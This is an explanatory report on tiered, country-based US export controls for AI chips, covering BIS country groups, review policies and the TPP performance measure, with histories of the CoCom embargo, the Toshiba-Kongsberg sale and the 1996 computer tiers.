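# Tiered country-based controls on AI exports and national security

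## How export controls sort countries, and why

An export control is a government rule that forbids companies to sell certain goods, software or technology abroad without permission. Under a tiered, country-based control, the government sorts foreign countries into groups and sets different terms for each. Buyers in a trusted group can purchase more or less freely, those in a middle group need a license or have to meet conditions, and those in a restricted group can get little or nothing. Governments have sorted countries this way since the early Cold War. In the 2020s the United States applied the method to AI chips, the processors used to train and run advanced AI models.

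The most ambitious version, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, sorted every country into three tiers. The United States never enforced it, and formally ended it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules for civilian goods with military uses. The 2026 rule also put a narrower control into force, which adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries where most buyers of AI chips need a license.

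### The four questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works from a rulebook called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Part 736*, a company can export without a license unless the regulations state a requirement, and in an introductory brochure, BIS describes the share of exports that need a license as relatively small. To find out whether a sale needs one, the exporter answers four questions, worded in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) as "What is it?", "Where is it going?", "Who will receive it?" and "What will they do with it?"

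The Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), assigns codes to sensitive goods. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers built around them under 4A090. The code and the destination together give a basic answer on whether an export needs a license, but the buyer or the intended use can add a requirement where the item and country alone would not.

Under the rules in force since November 19, 2026, whether a seller needs a license to export an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can depend on the destination, the buyer or the intended use. If a German company wants the chip for its own work, the destination does not trigger a license requirement. If a Thai company wants one, the seller needs a license because Thailand is among the five added countries. The seller also needs a license if the buyer is the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the EAR's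 headquarters rule treats a company by the country where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Neither the country nor the buyer triggers the requirement when a German data center orders the chip, but the intended use does if the seller knows that the center will rent out a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

### Groups, exceptions and review policies

Export controls sort countries into groups as destinations for exports. The official table is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. It uses four groups (C is empty), three of which have subgroups.

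| Group | Basis of membership | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 to A:4 | Membership, with some exceptions, in one of four international clubs that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and nuclear goods | Germany, Japan |
| A:5 and A:6 | Selection by the United States for wider use of license exceptions | United Arab Emirates (A:5) |
| B | A long general list with access to some license exceptions | Kenya, Brazil, Saudi Arabia |
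| D:1 to D:4 | US concern about national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile risks | Saudi Arabia, Vietnam |
| D:5 | A US arms embargo | China, Russia |
| E | Support for terrorism, or a unilateral US embargo | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria |

A country can be in several groups at once, so the groups don't form a simple ladder of tiers. Saudi Arabia is in both B and D, and Israel is in both A and D. Membership in an international club doesn't guarantee a country a favorable group. China and Russia both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the United States leaves them out of A:4, the subgroup for that club's members.

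The groups mainly show whether a license exception may apply, according to *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, by the training firm Learn Export Compliance. A license exception lets a seller export without applying for a license if the sale meets stated conditions. For most goods, a separate table, the Country Chart, shows whether the seller needs a license. For AI chips, however, BIS ties the license requirement itself to the groups. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored the earlier license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the five named countries.

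The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move a country to a different group when relations change. In 2019 it moved Venezuela from Group B to D:1 through D:4 (BIS, 2019). In July 2026 it eased controls on the United Arab Emirates, which had been in B, D:3 and D:4, by removing the country from both D subgroups and adding it to A:5 (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The change let exporters use several more exceptions, including the one for temporary exports, which a drone maker previously could not use to show certain drones at an Emirati arms fair.

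Even after the Emirates moved into one of the most favored country groups, BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips going there, lifting it only for government agencies and companies on an approved list. The requirement therefore still applied to chips for most private buyers.

When a seller needs a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which sets officials' starting position on the application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review lies between the two. The eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online text of the section that covers AI chips, includes a three-tier system based entirely on review policies. As of June 2026, a seller of certain quantum-computing items and advanced chipmaking technologies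 needed a license for every country. Applications for countries in groups A:1, A:5 and A:6 got a presumption of approval, those for groups D:1 and D:5 got a presumption of denial, and those for everywhere else generally got a case-by-case review.

Officials can therefore change what a country gets without moving it to another group. In January 2026, BIS kept China in group D:5 but shifted one class of chips for buyers there, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions (Federal Register, 2026).

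### Why chips, and how to measure them

Knowledge is hard to control because an engineer can email an algorithm abroad. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that computing power is much easier to control because it is physical and comes from a narrow, specialized supply chain. Nvidia and a few other companies design the leading chips. The main chokepoints in manufacturing them are in a handful of places, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Serious AI developers also need too many chips to smuggle in luggage. The plan for the United Arab Emirates that Egan describes, for example, involves 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

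Each of these points has a weakness. The narrow supply chain runs through allied countries, so American controls work only as long as those allies cooperate. Smugglers have moved smaller quantities of chips. The number of chips needed for a given result also keeps falling. Egan cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a model of fixed ability about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's model in two years with an eighth of the computing power. Chip controls look better suited to delaying a rival at the frontier than to permanently denying it any particular ability.

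A control on chips also needs a measure of how powerful a chip is. The EAR uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. TPP includes bit length because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones. Without it, the same chip would look twice as powerful in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

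For one H100, in the version for large data centers, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Nvidia rates the chip at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This figure counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as the EAR does.
2. In trillions, the speed is 989.
3. Multiplied by the bit length, 989 × 16 = 15,824.

With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles to about 1,979 trillion operations per second and the bit length halves, so the H100's TPP is still about 15,800 (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but these don't count under the EAR.

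TPP does not measure memory performance, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but considerably faster memory. That is presumably why, when BIS relaxed its review policy for China in January 2026, it limited the change to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

### The case for tiers

If a government bans chip sales to only one country, a company in that country can set up a subsidiary in a neighboring one, or pay a trader there to order the chips and ship them on. Moving goods from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one is usually called diversion. The original seller may see only a lawful sale to a lawful destination, so the ban's effectiveness depends on the checks in all the countries it doesn't cover. BIS chose its five countries in November 2026 for this reason, writing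 that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

The government could instead require a license for every sale to every country. That would close the gap in theory, but it would take time and use up goodwill. The paperwork is a small burden. BIS expected the July 2026 change for the Emirates to eliminate about 50 applications a year, saving 25 hours of form-filling and $950 in total. Delays are the bigger problem. Winter-Levy (2024) reports in *The AI Export Dilemma* that Microsoft repeatedly complained about how long it took to get licenses for its partnership with G42, the leading technology company in the Emirates. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government was citing the delays as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner. If every sale to Canada or Japan needed a license too, officials would spend much of their time on buyers who pose little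 risk, and close allies would have reason to resent it.

Tiers are a compromise in which the government readily allows sales to countries it trusts, refuses sales to countries it fears, and focuses its scrutiny on sales to those in between. They can also change how countries behave, since a government that tightens its own controls might be moved to a more favorable tier. BIS cited the Emirates' commitment to effective export controls when it moved the country up, and in November 2026 it threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion.

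The scheme has drawbacks. A published ranking shows each government how much the United States trusts it compared with its neighbors. An industry source, describing country-by-country chip quotas to Winter-Levy, used the word "trustometer." Country is also a crude measure of risk, because the same country can have both honest and dishonest buyers. And once sales to one middle country require a license, smugglers have a reason to try another country that doesn't require one. The November rule allows the Commerce Secretary to designate more countries, which suggests that BIS expects this.

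A list of named buyers lets officials restrict the companies they suspect without restricting everyone else in the country. BIS keeps several such lists, including the best known, the Entity List, to which it added 140 Chinese entities in December 2024, according to Egan. But officials must first know a company's name, and a listed company can trade through a new or obscure affiliate. In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap by extending its lists to companies at least half owned by listed parties. About six weeks later, it suspended the change for a year (Federal Register, 2025). The approved list for the Emirates instead names the buyers who may receive chips, so an unknown company can't get any without a license. This approach is probably harder to evade but slower to use, since each new buyer has to apply.

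A rule based only on quantity would require a license above some amount of computing power, regardless of the buyer or country. It would focus on huge clusters, which matter much more than a few chips in a university lab, and no government could complain about its rank. But it would also treat a cluster in London like one in Beijing, and buyers could split their orders to stay under the limit. BIS uses quantity as one part of the November rule. Data centers that serve Chinese companies need a license above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). To deter splitting, BIS adds together data centers that their operators run as a linked whole. The limit applies only to computing power for customers with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau, so the rule still sorts by country.

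### Four aims, and a conflict between two of them

Governments cite several aims for tiered controls on AI exports, and a rule can serve one aim well and another badly. A fixed list of these aims makes the later cases easier to judge.

1. **Keep chips and computing power from restricted states.** The fear is that a rival will use them for weapons, cyberattacks or espionage. Computing power counts as well as chips because of remote access: a company can use chips in another country over a network without ever importing one.
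2. **Keep the largest AI clusters under the jurisdiction of the exporting state and its allies.** A host government has physical access to the data centers on its soil. It could steal the models inside, or seize the buildings, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.
3. **Get buyers to accept security standards and political alignment.** Access to chips becomes a reward for guarding data centers properly, say, or for removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.
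4. **Keep foreign buyers on the exporter's technology.** Customers who build on one supplier's chips and software find it costly to switch. Egan points to Huawei's lead in 5G mobile networks: in late 2024, years after the United States had turned against the company, Congress was still authorizing another $3 billion to help rural operators tear out Chinese equipment.

Aims 1 and 4 can conflict, as in the hypothetical case of Belmora, a middle-group country whose companies want 20,000 H100s a year. If they can buy without a license, 5 percent of the chips leak to a restricted state. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is more than BIS's limit for data centers serving Chinese companies. If the exporting state requires licenses and inspections, leakage drops to 1 percent, but some Belmoran companies tire of waiting and turn to a rival supplier. Sales fall to 12,000 chips, of which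 120 leak. The controls serve aim 1 by keeping 880 chips a year from reaching the restricted state, but they set back aim 4 because the exporter loses 8,000 sales and the engineers at companies that switched will learn the rival's software.

How bad that bargain is depends on foreign availability, which is how easily a refused buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere. If the rival supplier has nothing comparable to sell, most Belmoran companies will wait for their licenses and the conflict nearly disappears. If the rival supplier is the restricted state itself, the 8,000 lost orders help fund its chip industry, and the control may eventually damage aim 1 too. At the end of 2024, Winter-Levy thought China was unlikely to export many advanced chips because it could not make enough for its own needs, but warned that this might not last.

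### Which aims should count

Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, spent three months interviewing dozens of company representatives, academics and officials in the United States and in places like Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. The interviewees disagreed about what export policy was for. Winter-Levy sorted their views into three strategies, but acknowledged that these groups were "crude" and that some people wanted controls on chips but not on software.

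Supporters of *control* put aims 1 and 2 first. They would keep the best AI technology within a small group of close allies, which would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Emirates. Winter-Levy found the clearest statement of this view in a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected breakthroughs within a few years that could upset the global balance of power. Some people who worry about AI accidents support the same policy because they think that the more countries join the race, the less time any of them will have for careful testing.

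Supporters of *diffusion* care most about aim 4. They want American technology to spread before Chinese suppliers can offer a real alternative, and they think controls tend to backfire. Their examples include British bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which they believe mostly shrank the market for British firms. They also cite American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow.

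Much of the disagreement between these two camps is over how quickly AI will shift power. If AI brings sudden leaps in power, even a short delay for a rival matters a great deal, and keeping 880 chips from a restricted state could justify the lost sales in Belmora. A short delay matters little if AI is more like electricity, which spread through economies over decades, because the advantage would then depend on how widely a country uses the technology. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Winter-Levy cites, argue that general-purpose technologies have historically shifted the balance of power slowly and indirectly.

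The strategy of *leverage* rests on aim 3. Its supporters would sell chips country by country in return for concessions, though they differ on what to ask for. The researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe wanted conditions tied to AI itself, such as strong protection for the files that contain a trained model. Others would bargain for votes at the United Nations, military bases or weaker ties to China. The seller must know what its chips are worth to the buyer, or it will either give away a strategic technology for minor favors or ask for too much and lose the deal, perhaps to China. Winter-Levy judged that the Biden administration was leaning toward leverage in December 2024, a month before it published the AI Diffusion Framework, and expected all three camps to have advocates under Donald Trump.

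## The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc and China

The first large system of this kind was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies founded it in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist countries, and ran it from Paris until March 31, 1994. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO relied on better technology rather than matching the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and conventional weapons, so it had to keep the Soviet Union from getting that technology, including civilian goods with military uses.

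By 1990 CoCom had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It was not based on a treaty, and according to a CIA paper from the early 1980s, its decisions did not bind members under international law. Each government wrote the shared rules into its own law and enforced them itself.

### How the embargo worked

The members agreed on which countries to proscribe and on three lists of goods, for arms, nuclear items and industrial products. The industrial list got the most attention because it covered dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools. Members presumed that sales of the most sensitive of these to proscribed countries were forbidden, much like today's presumption of denial. They promised to look favorably on suitable buyers for some others, and each government could decide alone on the least sensitive.

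A French company that wanted to sell a powerful computer to a Soviet hospital, for example, first applied to the French government. If France supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, and the request failed if any member objected. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union.

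Members also had to agree unanimously to take a product off the list. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) argued that this undermined the embargo, because one member's objection could keep an outdated item on the list, and governments that no longer believed in a control would enforce it half-heartedly.

The panel found that controls were weakest on sales to countries outside CoCom. Members licensed these sales as a precaution against diversion, but few of them checked the buyers. The United States tried to compensate by requiring foreign companies to get its permission before reselling American goods to another country. Most allies refused to help enforce the rule because they saw it as applying American law in their territory. About 90 percent of the resale applications, by value, came from US companies and their foreign affiliates, which suggests that foreign-owned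 companies mostly ignored the requirement.

### More than two groups

By the late 1980s, a country could hold any of at least five positions.

| Position | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom member | Japan, West Germany | Best US licensing terms, and a veto over exceptions |
| Cooperating outsider | Finland, Switzerland, Singapore | Some or most of the members' US licensing benefits |
| Other non-proscribed country | Malaysia, India | Ordinary US licensing, with extra Pentagon review for 15 countries seen as diversion risks |
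| Proscribed, on easier terms | China | Embargo only above a higher technical threshold |
| Proscribed | Soviet Union | Full embargo |

The controls on China changed with its politics. In the 1950s, CoCom's members banned more goods to China than to the Soviet Union, until Britain abandoned the extra controls in 1957. In 1985 the members agreed to a US proposal to make controls on China looser than those on the Soviet Union. They set technical limits, nicknamed the China Green Line, below which a government could approve a sale to China without asking CoCom. The limits were generous, and about two-thirds of the US license applications in a sample that the 1987 panel examined were for goods below the line. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989, the United States tightened its own terms again by telling officials to deny, delay or closely review licenses.

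Countries outside CoCom mattered more as they grew richer, because they bought more controlled goods and began to make their own. A CoCom subcommittee sorted about 20 of them into six groups, according to their sympathies and the quality of their controls. It classed Sweden and Switzerland as neutrals that did not share CoCom's objectives but applied some controls, and put Singapore among the countries that applied few or none. CoCom then wanted five things from such countries:

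1. Documents certifying imports and confirming delivery.
2. Controls on the resale of goods from CoCom members.
3. Controls on their own exports of equivalent products.
4. Help with checks on buyers, before and after shipment.
5. Cooperation in enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

In return, the United States offered nine licensing benefits, granted in stages as a country made progress. One was a decision on each license application within 15 days, or 30 with an extension. Another let companies resell American goods below the Green Line to China without U.S. approval. By late 1990 Finland and Switzerland had eight of the nine benefits, Austria had four, Sweden three and Singapore two. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987 but did not ratify it until 1989, and its first benefits were due only in late 1990.

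### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Companies in trusted countries committed the most damaging known breach of the embargo. In October 1980 the KGB told an executive of Wako Koeki, a Japanese company that traded with communist countries, that it wanted a machine to make propellers for large ships. Wako brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine supplied eight computer-controlled milling machines, some of which could move along nine axes to cut complex curved surfaces. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the electronic controls and the software. Toshiba Machine got the machines past the Japanese licensing authorities by describing them as a simpler model that the rules allowed.

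No inspector had caught the sale when Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for Wako, reported it to CoCom in 1985. It became a public scandal in 1987.

A footnote in the 1991 National Academies study states that the Soviet Union used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers, and that this "substantially decreased" the American ability to detect and track Soviet submarines and surface ships. The main text says only that such machines may have removed bottlenecks in Soviet military industry. The Soviet navy also had help from John Walker, an American spy who passed on secret US Navy documents and codes for nearly two decades until 1985, so it is hard to say how much of the Soviet improvement came from the machines.

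Japan prosecuted two senior executives, and the US House of Representatives moved to keep Toshiba products out of American military stores. In 1988 Congress passed a trade law that barred companies convicted of such sales from the US market for two to five years. CoCom had no power to fine or sanction anyone, so the serious threat to a company in Tokyo or Oslo was losing its American customers.

The case also shows why some goods should be controlled more tightly than others. The 1987 panel judged that losing a few items to the Soviet Union was usually not a serious risk, and that Soviet attempts to copy products such as dense semiconductor chips were generally unproductive. Losing manufacturing equipment was more serious because one machine could make many other goods. AI developers need large numbers of chips, so one smuggled crate helps a rival much less than one propeller-milling machine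 could.

### What the embargo achieved and what it cost

Much of the best evidence came from the Soviet side. In 1981 French intelligence obtained the Farewell papers, a set of Soviet documents on the effort to acquire Western technology. The National Academies panel of 1987 drew on them and on American intelligence, and found that the Soviet Union was paying at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it bought illegally and meeting only about a third of its requirements each year. But about 70 percent of the Western items it acquired were under some form of export control. The panel concluded that controls slowed such a well-financed effort and made it more expensive, but rarely stopped it completely. The panel did not know how much these delays had held up Soviet weapons.

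A study that the Defense Department sponsored in 1985 estimated that approving the rejected license applications it examined would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. The panel gave this estimate little weight. The study assumed that refusing a license kept the technology out of Soviet hands, without checking whether Soviet buyers had got it elsewhere, and the department did not send the supporting data when the panel asked.

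Both panels put the Soviet Union roughly 5 to 10 years behind the West in most of the technologies they considered. The embargo probably accounts for some of this gap but not all of it, because the Soviet economy was also bad at innovation for internal reasons. Scholars have since blamed central planning, ideological interference in science and the decision to depend on Western designs. Soviet engineers spent years copying IBM's System/360 computers, for example, which tied them to machines that IBM was already replacing. The 1987 panel doubted that even an influx of Western technology would close much of the gap while the West kept innovating.

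By the end of the 1980s, supplies from countries outside CoCom were also weakening the controls. The Soviet Union could legally buy personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, and CoCom freed most personal computers from control in 1990. The 1991 panel found that Soviet diversion had continued through that year.

In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a report for the 1987 panel, the economic consultant William Finan calculated that American controls cost the US economy $9.3 billion and eliminated 188,000 jobs in 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries accounted for $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to communist countries for only $1.4 billion. Most of the damage was therefore to trade with friendly countries, where American rules were stricter and slower than those of other CoCom members. The estimate covers the American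 system and is a poor guide to the cost of the shared embargo.

The estimate may also be too high. In *Export Controls*, a report for the US Congress, Elwell (2000) argued that lost sales overstate the harm to an economy because the workers and factories involved can produce something else, and suggested that the real loss was between 5 and 35 percent of the lost exports. Applied to Finan's $7.3 billion of lost exports, that gives about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. Neither figure counts customers who switched suppliers for good. In the 1987 panel's survey of American exporters, 38 percent had customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier to avoid the controls.

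Licensing also took up officials' attention. US companies filed 122,606 applications for individual licenses in 1985, about 90 percent of them for sales to non-communist countries. "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs," a US customs officer stationed abroad told the panel. The panel wanted to abolish most licensing among countries with equivalent controls, so that officials could concentrate on the few technologies that mattered and the countries most likely to leak them.

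According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary who had pushed for tighter controls, called the 1987 study the work of "largely interested parties" because the panel included officers of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. His objection is a fair warning about the cost estimates, which rested partly on surveys of exporters. It is less persuasive against the findings on Soviet acquisitions, since a former Air Force chief of staff led the panel and a former defense secretary and a former director of the National Security Agency sat on it.

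### What replaced CoCom

When the Cold War ended, the allies lost the enemy that had held CoCom together. The 1991 National Academies panel reported that European support for long-term controls on dual-use goods was disappearing rapidly. It proposed making the control list much shorter and allowing sales to the Soviet Union if members could verify that the use was civilian. The members instead dissolved CoCom in 1994 and kept many of its restrictions in their national laws until the Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996.

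The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members keep common lists of sensitive goods and exchange information about some of their exports. But the arrangement is not aimed at a named adversary, and no member can veto another's sale, so Germany alone decides whether to sell a listed machine to China.

Wassenaar members still need unanimity to add goods to the lists. CoCom had the same rule, but its members were allies facing a common opponent. Russia belongs to Wassenaar and can block controls that other members want partly because of concerns about Russia. It objected to several proposals in 2022 and 2023, and countries including the United States, the Netherlands and Spain adopted their own controls instead.

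Without a shared list of proscribed countries, the United States had to decide for itself how to treat each destination. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers for exports of powerful computers. But American controls became less effective because, as Elwell pointed out, Wassenaar's loose structure let allied controls diverge from them. A buyer refused by the United States had a better chance of finding an equivalent product in an allied country.

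### Denial and leverage

CoCom's embargo leaked, but it served aim 1, keeping technology from restricted states, about as well as such an embargo could. It had unusual advantages, since its members made most of the restricted goods and agreed on the threat. The Soviet bloc had also cut itself off, and a paper from the Jamestown Foundation (2023) argues that the Iron Curtain and China's insularity were themselves export barriers. Refusing to trade with the bloc cost little because the bloc took less than 1 percent of US exports in 1985, while CoCom countries took over 60 percent. China today trades far more with the West, so a similar embargo would be harder to police and would cost exporters more.

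The results on aim 3, getting buyers to accept security standards, were weaker. Neutral countries tightened their controls in return for better access, which is evidence that graded rewards can change behavior. But the 1987 panel found that none of the agreements reached by then came close to what the United States had asked for. The European neutrals agreed to protect selected goods imported from CoCom countries, but in most cases they did not agree to control their own equivalent products.

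Neutral countries had little reason to cooperate further. Only the United States offered rewards, and a country that refused to cooperate faced no real penalty. Other CoCom members rarely restricted sales of dual-use goods to neutral countries, so a Swedish company that disliked American conditions could often buy from West Germany or Japan. American pressure was strongest where the United States was the only supplier, and the 1991 National Academies panel noted that such cases were becoming rarer.

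## The four computer tiers of the United States from 1996

In October 1995, a year and a half after CoCom dissolved, President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would sort foreign countries into four groups for exports of powerful computers. Under the existing rules, companies needed a license to sell any computer above a single speed limit to almost any country. White House press secretary Mike McCurry had hinted at a change by saying that "London is not like dealing with Baghdad," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers*.

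The computer tiers are the closest precedent for today's controls on AI chips. They tied each country's export terms to a single measure of computing power, and that measure caused many of the tiers' problems. The AI rules also use a single measure, total processing performance (TPP).

### The January 1996 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) put the plan into force with its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The rule measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II, a common chip in 1998, came to about 408 MTOPS.

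| Tier | Countries | Terms in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada, Mexico and most of Western Europe | No license at any speed |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Singapore, Poland and Brazil | License above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | License above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and above 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programs |
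| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtual embargo |

Tier 3 had a different meaning in 1996 than in the AI Diffusion Framework of 2025. The 1996 tier 3 was a middle group that the United States treated with caution, and tier 4 was the bottom group. Tier 3 included Israel as well as China and Russia, and civilian buyers there could get fairly powerful computers without a license. Under the 2025 framework, tier 3 was the bottom group, and its members could get almost no advanced AI chips.

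According to the White House's October 1995 fact sheet, *Export Controls on Computers*, officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be sold openly worldwide within two years. They judged that many important military uses needed at least 10,000 MTOPS. They assigned countries to tiers by six criteria: weapons programs, membership in nonproliferation agreements, quality of export controls, relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions and licensing history.

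The rule also changed who checked the buyers. Before 1996, only sales to Japan were exempt from individual licenses, so officials saw nearly every sale in advance. Under the 1996 rule, the seller decided whether it needed a license. A company with an order from Beijing for a 5,000-MTOPS computer could ship it without a license to a civilian university, but had to apply for one if the buyer was a missile institute. According to *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), some officials and industry representatives thought that companies lacked the information to tell Chinese civilian buyers from military ones.

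The Commerce Department approved 395 license applications for these computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330 over the same period, though some of that growth would probably have happened under the old rules. From January 1996 to September 1997, tier 1 countries bought 72 percent of the machines and tier 3 countries bought less than 6 percent. China bought 77, the most of any tier 3 country, all without individual licenses.

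### Computers for weapons laboratories

Within a year, two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American computers exported without licenses. The USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reproduces the Justice Department's account of the larger sale, to the Arzamas-16 laboratory. In February 1996, IBM applied for an American license to sell the laboratory one computer, to be shipped from Germany. In May, the German government told IBM that it would not approve the export.

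That same month, IBM's Russian subsidiary began separate talks with a Russian company called Ofort about a network of computers joined by high-speed switches. The subsidiary knew that the machines were for Arzamas-16. But it told IBM's headquarters that they were for oil field research, as Miller (1998) reported in the Washington Post. Trucks carried 16 of the computers from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16 in October 1996, and another followed in February 1997. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million. Russia at first declined to return the computers, but later moved 16 of them to a civilian center under an agreement with the US Energy Department, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

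Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sent four machines to the other laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, in September 1996. The buyer said it would use them to model pollution, the atmosphere and reactor safety, and Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had therefore seen no need for a license. At about the same time, the White House refused IBM and Hewlett Packard licenses for similar sales to the same laboratory, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. Both companies lost the business to Silicon Graphics, which had not applied for a license. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in January 2003 and agreed to a $1 million criminal fine.

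The best-known Chinese case involved a sale through Hong Kong, which was in tier 2, while mainland China was in tier 3. According to a House select committee's *Concerns Over High Performance Computer Exporters' Ability to Review End-Users*, a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in December 1996. The computer changed hands before delivery and went to what the reseller called an educational institute in the city of Changsha. China's trade ministry later told American diplomats that the educational institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. *Supercomputer Export Controls* (1997), the Wisconsin Project's testimony to Congress, cited press reports that the machine was at a university run by the Chinese army. Sun got the computer back in November 1997.

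### Advance notice and checks after delivery

Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. The act required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any tier 3 country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department or the arms control agency objected in writing within ten days, the seller needed a license. The Commerce Department also had to check every such computer after delivery, and the president had to justify to Congress any increase in the thresholds.

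The notices gave officials a chance to stop a sale, but only if they recognized the buyer. A November 1998 Defense Department study, cited by the House select committee, found that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. They also had many notices to read. In the first nine months of 1998, exporters gave notice of plans to sell 434 computers to China.

The checks required the host government's cooperation. China had refused them since the early 1980s, and when it agreed in June 1998, it insisted that its own ministry conduct them. American officials could attend only by invitation, and China ruled out any check more than six months after a computer arrived. By mid-November 1998, the two governments had completed one check. In January 2002, according to the Commerce Department, more than 700 checks in China were still outstanding.

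GAO found that even a completed check showed only where the computer was, not how the buyer used it, and that the visiting officials had no specific computer training. Staff at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a buyer could easily conceal the real use. An expert could have examined the computer's internal records, but this would have been costly and intrusive. A visit could have revealed a diversion like the one to Changsha, but it would have been useless at Arzamas-16, because the computers were where the seller had meant to send them.

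### Why the thresholds kept rising

The table shows how powerful a computer any tier 3 buyer, including a military one, could get without an individual license.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in six years, an average of one doubling about every 11 months. Civilian buyers had a higher limit than military buyers until August 2000, when the government dropped the distinction.

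The main reason was that ordinary computers kept reaching the limits. In July 1999, the White House warned that by autumn a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed 2,000 MTOPS. Without a change, officials would have had to review sales of office equipment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association praised one of the increases but called it only a "temporary reprieve" (CCIA, 2000).

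The administration based its August 2000 limit on the computers it expected to reach the market soon. Chip makers planned to sell a 6,100-MTOPS processor that fall, and a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000 MTOPS. An eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS was due in early 2001. The administration set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000 MTOPS. The White House called this level "realistic and enforceable" for the next six months, and acknowledged that no clear line separated militarily useful computers from the rest.

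The limits followed the market, with little regard for what a foreign military could do with the computers. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that the president's justification covered only 22 of 172 known military applications for computers up to the new limit. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the US Defense Department's military computing needs, according to GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002), so a license requirement above that level protected very little.

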